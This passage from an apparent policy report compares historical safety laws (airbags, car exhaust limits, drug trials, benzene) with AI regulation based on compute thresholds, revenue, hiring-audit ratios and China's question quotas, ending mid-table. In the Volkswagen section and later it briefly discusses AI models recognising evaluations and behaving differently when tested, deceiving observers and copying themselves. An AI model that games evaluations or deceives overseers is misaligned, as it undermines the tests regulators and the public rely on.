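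The delay probably led to avoidable deaths. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 American lives between 1987 and 2017, and Mashaw and Harfst conclude in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have caused deaths. But they also cite NHTSA research suggesting that much of the fall in road deaths since 1966 would have happened without better safety technology, so the law probably doesn't deserve credit for all of it.

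The validity question that the court had left open arose again in the 1990s, when passenger airbags injured and killed children and small adults. The compliance test used a dummy that represented a man of average size, so its results were consistent no matter who ran it, but they applied to only one kind of passenger. NHTSA later required tests with a family of dummies of different sizes.

### Exhaust limits that no car could meet

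When Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, officials could already measure car exhaust, but no existing car could meet the new limits. Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Equitable Growth (2016) calls this probably the most famous American example of *technology-forcing* legislation, which sets a target that existing technology cannot reach so that companies have to invent something better.

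Congress had taken a gentler approach in the 1960s, letting officials set limits on car pollution based on what was already feasible. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary testified that pollution-control technology had meandered until regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

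The 1970 law allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still unavailable. Several companies applied in 1972. Ruckelshaus had data from 500 test cars, of which only one met the limits, and no car had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. He refused the applications anyway, after adjusting the companies' figures for the lead content of future petrol, wear on the equipment and differences between prototypes and production cars, and predicting that the companies could comply.

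An official who helped hear the applications explained why wrongly refusing them seemed safer than wrongly granting them. If EPA refused and the companies then failed, it could still relax the limits. If EPA suspended the limits and the technology turned out to exist, it would be too late to make companies use it in 1975. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in pollution control. If EPA held firm and then relaxed the limits at the last moment to suit the slowest company, Ford would be left selling cleaner cars that drove worse than its competitors'. A rule that everyone expects the government to relax can therefore put a company that works to meet it at a disadvantage. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one, and sent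 the case back to EPA.

In the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits. He made the California limits strict enough to require catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so companies could learn to mass-produce converters without risking a shutdown of the whole industry.

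| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim 1975 limits, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim 1975 limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Congress delayed the deadlines again in 1974 and 1977, and in 1977 it also relaxed the final nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. According to EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original deadline for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement delayed in the courts.

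Even so, the interim limits for 1975 were about 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The missed target led to a large cut, probably sooner than a law based on existing technology would have.

Carmakers' reasons for delay changed as the technology improved. In 1973 every carmaker told EPA that catalysts were not yet available and effective enough to meet the limits. According to an article in the Congressional Record, by 1975 research by EPA and the National Academy of Sciences left little doubt that the limits were technically feasible, and carmakers were arguing that the last part of the emissions cut was not worth its cost. They may have been right about the cost, but better evidence on feasibility did not end their opposition.

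Forcing the technology also had a side effect that officials had not measured in advance. When the White House proposed changing the limits in 1975, it cited EPA's concern that cars with converters emitted a mist of sulphuric acid that could be a serious health hazard. Later measurements found much less of the acid near roads than officials had feared.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Officials checked cars against exhaust limits by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Anyone who knew the schedule could design a car to pollute less during the test than on the road. This weakness took decades to become widely known. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US charges that they had exploited it.

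Volkswagen's diesel cars were a later case of cheating on emissions tests. Their software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect a test, then switched the pollution controls fully on. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA made the cheating public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The European Union has since added a road test to its laboratory test.

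The laboratory test was precise and repeatable enough that it would have satisfied the judges who rejected the crash-test dummy. But making a test more repeatable can also make it easier to cheat, because a test that always follows the same pattern is easy to recognise.

AI models that recognise evaluations create a similar problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, and investigators could look for the code and charge the people responsible. But a model may learn to recognise tests during training without its developer knowing, and there may be no single piece of code to find. Road testing exposed Volkswagen's cheating because the cars' software could not detect it. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor a released model in ordinary use, which can reveal common misbehaviour but may come too late to prevent a rare disaster.

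### Drug trials

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than a hundred people, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

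Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Feeding the elixir to laboratory animals would have shown that it was poisonous, but laboratories had no agreed tests for subtler or slower harm. The law called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" rather than listing specific tests, so companies had to use better methods as scientists developed them. An application took effect after a fixed period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

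This loosely worded law prevented a disaster in 1960 and 1961. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to clear the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was incomplete. Her concerns included nerve damage. Nobody had yet shown that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. The FDA had no test for birth defects, but the law put the burden of proof on the company, so Kelsey's doubts about other risks were enough to keep the drug off the market.

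The scandal helped Congress pass a stricter law in 1962, which also required companies to show that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In a *controlled trial*, researchers compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not, often choosing by chance who gets it. British researchers had already published a well-known randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1948. But many doctors still relied on their own impressions of whether a drug helped, and companies had little reason to pay for trials that might show it did not.

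In 1970 the FDA set out in detail what counted as an adequate trial under the 1962 law, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973. The FDA also asked expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

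The legal duty came eight years before the official definition of the test. The review of old drugs took until the 1980s, and patients kept buying ineffective medicines in the meantime. Good drugs also took longer to reach patients under the stricter rule. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and harmed consumers overall. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. Both sides had better data than anyone could have had before the law, because the trials it required produced much of the evidence about which drugs were worth having.

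### The benzene limit

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, tried to lower the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Inspectors could measure benzene at those levels, but OSHA had no estimate of how many workers would fall ill at each one. It argued that no level of a cancer-causing substance was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

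In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The main opinion, which four of the nine justices joined in whole or in part, said that OSHA must first find that the existing level posed a *significant risk* and that the new one would reduce it. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well want to act if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol fumes would kill. The justices said that OSHA need not be certain and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Marshall, in dissent, complained that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

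After the 1980 ruling, OSHA could hardly regulate a cancer-causing substance without a numerical estimate of the risk, which American agencies had begun to make in the 1970s. White, Infante and Chu published an estimate of leukaemia deaths from benzene at work in 1982, but OSHA did not readopt the limit of 1 part per million until 1987. It estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one.

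Nine years is a fifth of a 45-year working life. By those figures, if the risk rises in proportion to exposure, someone who spent the whole delay at 10 parts per million instead of 1 had an extra risk of about 17 in 1,000. Few workers breathed that much benzene all the time, so the total harm was far smaller than this rate implies. Nicholson and Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths.

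The missing estimate was the decisive legal reason for the 1980 defeat. The Court said so, and the limit later survived when an estimate supported it. The missing estimate explains the last five years of the delay less well, because by then an estimate had been published and the Reagan administration was trying to reduce regulation. An AI law that forbids "unreasonable risk" could face the same problem if a court decided that a regulator must quantify the risk before acting.

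### Europe's late definition of hormone disruptors

A 2012 European law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, restricts chemicals that interfere with hormones. It gave the European Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals, but the Commission missed the deadline.

Scientists had not yet tested for every way a chemical might disrupt hormones, but they could start from a definition that the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme had published in 2002. The harder dispute was over policy. Some governments and companies wanted the criteria to include potency, so that a substance with a weak effect at high doses might escape a ban. Others thought identifying a hazard should be separate from deciding how much of it to tolerate. Chemical and pesticide makers also pressed the Commission to study the economic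 effects first.

The Commission began such a study and gave it as a reason for the delay. Sweden took the Commission to court, with support from several other governments, the European Parliament and the Council. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The judges said that the law did not make the deadline depend on an economic assessment, and that the criteria had to be based on science.

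Even then, the Commission did not adopt the criteria for biocides until September 2017, and they applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline. The criteria closely follow the 2002 definition. A substance counts as a hormone disruptor if it has a harmful effect, acts on the hormone system, and causes the harm through that action. Since that definition was already eleven years old when the deadline passed, missing science cannot explain much of the delay.

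Until the Commission defined hormone disruptors, officials had to treat a substance as one if it was suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction. These interim criteria were crude, and could miss real disruptors and include substances that were not. Still, they avoided the main fault of a sunrise clause without a final deadline, because the Commission could not suspend the restriction altogether by failing to write the definition.

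The cost of this delay is much harder to estimate than that of the benzene delay. Trasande and colleagues estimated in 2015 that hormone-disrupting chemicals cost the European Union about €157 billion a year in illness and lost earnings. But that figure depends heavily on expert judgements about causation, which other scientists dispute, and it includes exposures that earlier criteria for biocides would not have prevented.

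### How a legal demand creates measurement

The obvious way for a law to produce better tests is to make companies pay for them. A drug company that cannot sell a product without a trial will pay for the trial. That creates steady work for people who know how to run trials, and they learn what to improve from each disputed result.

Law can also bring together knowledge that companies hold separately. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how a 1969 court settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions control, so nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. EPA staff worked out what was possible through hearings, held between 1972 and 1975, on whether to suspend the emissions limits. They could demand documents from catalyst makers and from companies that had not applied for a suspension, which a research grant would not have let them do.

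Opponents of a rule may help improve the test, because they have the strongest reason to look for its faults. When the crash-test dummy specification became the basis of a legal duty, carmakers explained exactly what was wrong with the neck, chest and head, and General Motors sent NHTSA suggested corrections. Researchers had known that the specification was loose, but this mattered much less while they used the dummy only for research.

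Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA generally had to show that an industrial chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it before it could make a company test the chemical, even though the test was meant to supply the evidence of danger. Some 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews, and over the next three decades it required tests of only about 200 of them. In 2016, Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests.

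The successful laws had four conditions in common, and AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | How it helped | Position for frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A visible harm | The elixir deaths gave Congress a reason to act and showed what tests had to catch | AI agents have broken into outside systems, but the worst feared harms have not happened |
| A stable thing to test | A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval | A developer can freeze a model, but its tools and uses change and a successor soon replaces it |
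| An agency with power and money | NHTSA could enter factories, demand records and fund research | The federal testing centre depends on companies' consent |
| Companies that must pay for tests | No new drug could go on sale without evidence | Illinois will require audits from 2028, but no federal law requires safety tests |

In the 1966 law, Congress authorised up to $11 million for the first year of car safety work, excluding tyres, and $23 million by the third. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, so the first-year limit would be more than $100 million today, at least ten times what Congress provided for the American AI Safety Institute in 2024.

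A legislature could supply the power, the money and the duty to pay within a year or two if it wanted to, but it cannot stop the product from changing.

### What the comparison leaves out

These cases are well known partly because the measurements eventually arrived, so they are weak evidence of how often early laws succeed. The 1966 car safety law also led to a failure. It gave officials two years to create a uniform system for grading tyre quality, but the grades did not start to apply until 1979. In 1983 NHTSA suspended the tread wear grade because the results varied too much, and a court restored it the next year. The same Congress, agency and industry produced both the crash test and the tyre grades, so a legal demand for measurement does not guarantee a good one.

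A rule can also become less sensible as measurement improves. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process that did not apply to people, and the label requirement ended in 2000. The 1958 law had not allowed officials to consider whether a result in rats mattered for humans. The drug law of 1938 remained more workable because its wording let the FDA accept new methods.

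The comparison is also weak for laws that came before measurement, since nobody can know what would have happened if they had passed later. Airbags might have spread through customer demand, and doctors might have adopted controlled trials without the FDA. The benzene case is easier to judge because the same agency adopted the same limit twice, so assessing the harm from waiting doesn't require imagining a different rule.

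Some differences between AI and these older fields matter less than they seem to. AI tests are immature, but so were the crash-test dummy in 1971 and the idea of an adequate drug trial in 1962. The argument that AI lacks the causal theory behind cars and drugs is more serious for predicting rare failures. But Kelsey refused an incomplete application for thalidomide without understanding how it caused birth defects, or even knowing that it did.

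The speed at which AI changes matters more. The FDA could take eight years to define an adequate trial because the drugs did not change in the meantime. Over a similar period, AI developers would replace their models many times, and a test that was valid at the start might be useless by the end. This makes it less likely that an early AI law would lead to one settled test, as the car safety law eventually did. It also weakens the case for waiting, because a legislature that waits for a mature test of today's models may receive it after those models are no longer used.

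Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. EPA could grant carmakers another year because a year of dirtier exhaust did limited harm. Companies can recall a faulty car or drug, but not a model whose weights people have already copied. For that kind of release, the thalidomide case is a better guide than the exhaust limits, because the important decision there was who had to prove what before the product went on sale.

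Weak measurement stopped the first version of two of these rules, but after measurement improved, governments still delayed for other reasons. NHTSA had a better dummy within a year of losing in court, yet the protection it was meant to test took more than a decade to become compulsory. OSHA had a published risk estimate five years before it restored the benzene limit, and the Commission had a usable definition of hormone disruptors before its deadline was set.

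## AI rules built on what is easy to count

The officials who waited for a benzene estimate wanted the right number before they acted. A legislature can instead act at once using whatever number it already has, but it may then regulate the wrong thing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, yet several AI laws contain exact figures for computing power, company revenue, hiring rates or test questions.

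### Proxies, streetlights and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what the legislature cares about. It can fail because the legislature chose it badly or because companies change their behavior in response to it.

The *streetlight effect* is the choice of a bad proxy because it is easy to measure. The name comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ren and others found that many benchmarks meant to show whether AI models are harmless mostly reflected how capable the models were in general. A regulator who adopted these benchmarks could reward more capable models in the belief that they were safer.

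*Goodhart's law* concerns how people respond to a measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and people usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a hospital must treat patients within four hours of arrival, for example, managers can meet the target by leaving patients in ambulances outside. Volkswagen's software exploited exhaust tests in a similar way.

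How much a bad proxy matters depends on how the law uses it. A *coverage proxy* determines who has to follow a rule, and a *compliance proxy* determines whether they have followed it. For example, a law might require every lorry above a certain weight to pass a brake test. Weight is the coverage proxy, and the test result is the compliance proxy. If the weight limit is too low, some owners of safe lorries lose a morning to an unnecessary test, but if the brake test is bad, lorries with faulty brakes go back on the road with a certificate.

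### Counting the operations

The best-known proxy for deciding which models an AI law covers is the compute threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

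Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

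6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold and well below the American one. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) puts it at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the main training run at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

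An inspector can check the reported number of operations against the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40% of that in practice, they need about 65 days for 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that reported half as many operations for the same chips and the same 65 days would have to explain the discrepancy. The two methods seldom agree exactly. Erben and colleagues found that they differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and suggest that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean. If one method gave 0.8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.4 × 10²⁵, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

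An error of that size would be alarming in a safety test, but it matters less for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten. The measure also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and large totals cost so much that the rule falls mainly on rich companies. Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute is the best proxy available before a model's release, but say its link to capability has weakened.

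### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, so new models with that ability would fall below the American threshold without being less dangerous. Further training can also improve a model substantially with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% as much compute as the original run.

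*Distillation* is a bigger problem. It means using a large "teacher" model to produce answers or predictions, then training a smaller "student" model on them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the student can inherit abilities that its own training run would not have given it. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, even if its teacher was one of the strongest models in the world.

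The law then needs a rule for which compute to count. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher model uses to label data during the student model's training, but not the compute used to generate a standard dataset that any developer could reuse. That rule is sensible, but two developers could report different totals for similar student models. New York's legislature tried another solution in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million.

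The total excludes computing used after training. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one correct answer. This helps when the user can recognise the right answer, as a hacker can when a break-in works. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly.

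*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and the compute it uses to answer. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much to answer. This score is closer to how people use current models, but it is harder to put in a statute because a developer knows the training total before release, while a customer can decide to use more compute for answers a year later.

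Some dangerous models are small. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe a drug-discovery model that took less than six hours on a company's own server to generate 40,000 molecules that scored as toxic to humans, including known chemical weapons. It wasn't a language model, and it fell far below every compute threshold in current law. ESM3, a biological model, was trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it under a separate power in the Act, which covers models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

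That power makes the European threshold a presumption rather than a strict boundary. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the Act's designation criteria concerns compute. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only part of the definition that gives a definite answer. An official with little time will probably start with the models above the threshold and may never review the others.

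Goodhart's law has so far been a milder problem. A developer can stay under the threshold by training less, but it would usually get a worse model and lose customers just to avoid some reports. Distillation and longer reasoning make those losses smaller. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of "cumulative compute" gives developers a reason to design systems that satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

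### Newsom's objection and the reply

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought its focus on the largest models would give a false sense of security about smaller ones. The drug-discovery model suggests he was right about small models. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, similarly doubts that training compute is a sufficient or even necessary sign of risk.

Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but they argue that thresholds based on them "may be the only tenable proxy available" until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. They limit this defence to process duties such as registration, where a mistaken threshold causes only some unnecessary paperwork. For a law that restricts what developers can release, they would want a careful weighing of costs and benefits and a way to adapt the criteria.

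This answers the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, but Newsom was at least as worried about dangerous models that a threshold leaves out. The best reply is that those models would be just as unregulated without the law, so the public is worse off only if the threshold makes officials stop looking for danger in models below it. That could happen, but a legislature can reduce the risk by letting officials designate smaller models for regulation, as the EU does.

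The defence also fits SB 53, the law Newsom signed in 2025, better than it fits SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so a company it wrongly covers faces mainly paperwork. SB 1047 would have placed a heavier burden on such a company because its requirements went beyond process duties.

### Revenue as a second filter

SB 1047 combined its compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. The later laws in California, New York and Illinois use annual revenue instead of training cost, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers that take in more than $500 million. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must still report serious incidents but doesn't have to publish a full safety framework.

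Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts and hard to game, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety plan. Legislators can also use it to judge which companies can afford an auditor. But they can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with no revenue but several billion dollars from investors could train one of the most powerful models in the world. The FRONTIER Act would cover that company because it counts spending on AI development instead of revenue.

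A revenue threshold makes the most sense as a way to divide the cost of regulation among developers. When a duty costs little to meet and produces valuable information, as incident reporting does, there is little reason to exempt a developer because its revenue is low.

### The European threshold that nobody has updated

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without a new law. But "when necessary" doesn't specify how far or in which direction to move the threshold, so somebody has to decide what it is for.

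If the threshold is meant to catch every model with a certain level of ability, the Commission should lower it as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to catch only the few most advanced models, the Commission should raise it as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues prefer to target the top 10 to 20 models, and recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. One reason they give is that the regulator has limited capacity to evaluate models.

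The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If 40 models crossed the threshold, the unit would have less than one person per model. With 10 to 20 models, it would have roughly two to four. Raising the threshold would let the unit do its work properly, but it would be a response to a shortage of staff and would not show that the newly exempt models were safe.

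Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the threshold is supposed to stand for.

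Even so, the threshold has not changed. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Ansari's survey in September still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. A rule based on something countable is easy to write, but changing it is a political decision because each change moves specific companies in or out of the law's scope.

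### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which officials began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, but does not have to judge whether the tool is fair in general.

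Suppose a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women. The impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio can miss bias in several ways. It doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. For tools that give scores, auditors must count how many people in each group score above the median. Two groups could be equal by that count but very unequal in the top 5%, which matters if an employer interviews only the top 5%. The law also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, not age, disability or pregnancy.

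For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The reports show how loosely an auditor can apply even a simple formula. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports used such data. One auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring.

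Missing data can change an audit's result. Some 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the selection rates above, plus 200 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 280 of 1,200 women, or 23%, and the ratio falls to 0.58. If it selected them all instead, it selected 480 of 1,200, or 40%, and the ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumptions about who was missing. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which still makes a clean audit hard to trust.

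Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer with a low ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. In the audits the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but these may not be typical of hiring software in general, since employers with low ratios may be less likely to publish.

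In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

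Better evaluation science would have improved the ratio, but it would not have helped the department notice that a company had posted no audit. Weak science also doesn't fully explain what the law leaves out. The law omits age, for example, though employers could count applicants over 40 as easily as they count women. It uses the categories that large American employers already report to the federal government, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying helped to keep other categories out.

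### China's question quotas

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for AI safety. Its rules on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and many providers must assess their service and register it with the authorities before launch. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document, TC260-003, with instructions for doing so. It appeared only 15 months after ChatGPT's release, so poor tests evidently did not delay it for long.

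The document lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern political content and discrimination, and the rest include trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 98% of those must be acceptable. The provider must also write three banks of questions and test the model on a random sample from each.

| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
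|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is a good defence against Goodhart's law. A provider could pass a test of refusals by making its model refuse everything, but that model would fail on the harmless questions. Some of these touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every question that mentions those subjects.

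China replaced the document with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and still uses question banks and pass rates. The standard is formally voluntary, but a provider that needs approval has good reason to follow it.

A pass shows that the model gave acceptable answers to most of a sample of questions that its own provider wrote. In a sample of 1,000, up to 100 answers can be unacceptable. The pass mark applies to the whole sample, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness in one area. The 2024 document required only 20 questions on some risks, including the disclosure of trade secrets. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of those, and the model could fail all ten and still pass.

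Since the provider knows the questions, it can also train the model on them. This is harder to do because the 2024 document asked providers to update their question banks at least once a month, and officials run their own tests. But none of the quotas covers a user who rewords a forbidden request 50 times, or a model that takes actions on other people's computers.

The 2024 document did tell providers to be careful about more serious dangers, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI to make malicious software or biological and chemical weapons. But it gave no question bank, sample size or pass rate for any of these. A provider short of time will probably work on the risks that have numerical standards.

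### Which harms nobody counts

Rules built on what is easy to count can miss harms for different reasons. Some harms have no valid test, such as deception by a model that can detect when it is being observed. Others develop only when millions of people use a system, so neither training compute nor an audit of one employer can reveal them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring how widely a model is used, because a small bias can matter a great deal in a model with a huge audience.

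A rule that measures each part of a process separately can also miss harm from the process as a whole. Hiring may involve an advertisement targeted by one algorithm, a CV filter made by another company and an interview with a manager. Each step might have an impact ratio above 0.8 while the whole process does not. With three steps at 0.9 each, the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

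Age discrimination in New York is different because the city could have asked for the figures and didn't. Weak measurement doesn't explain why a law omits a harm that someone could have counted.

### When a crude proxy is better than none

This example uses invented numbers. Of 100 AI models, 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 20 models, including 7 of the dangerous ones, and developers must file a report on each covered model. Each report costs 1, and a report on a dangerous model is worth 10 because officials can act sooner. The threshold's net benefit is 7 × 10 − 20 = 50. The table compares the threshold with other rules, and with a heavier duty that costs 5 per model and brings the same benefit.

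| Rule | Value if the duty costs 1 | Value if the duty costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold covering 20 models, 7 of them dangerous | 50 | −30 |
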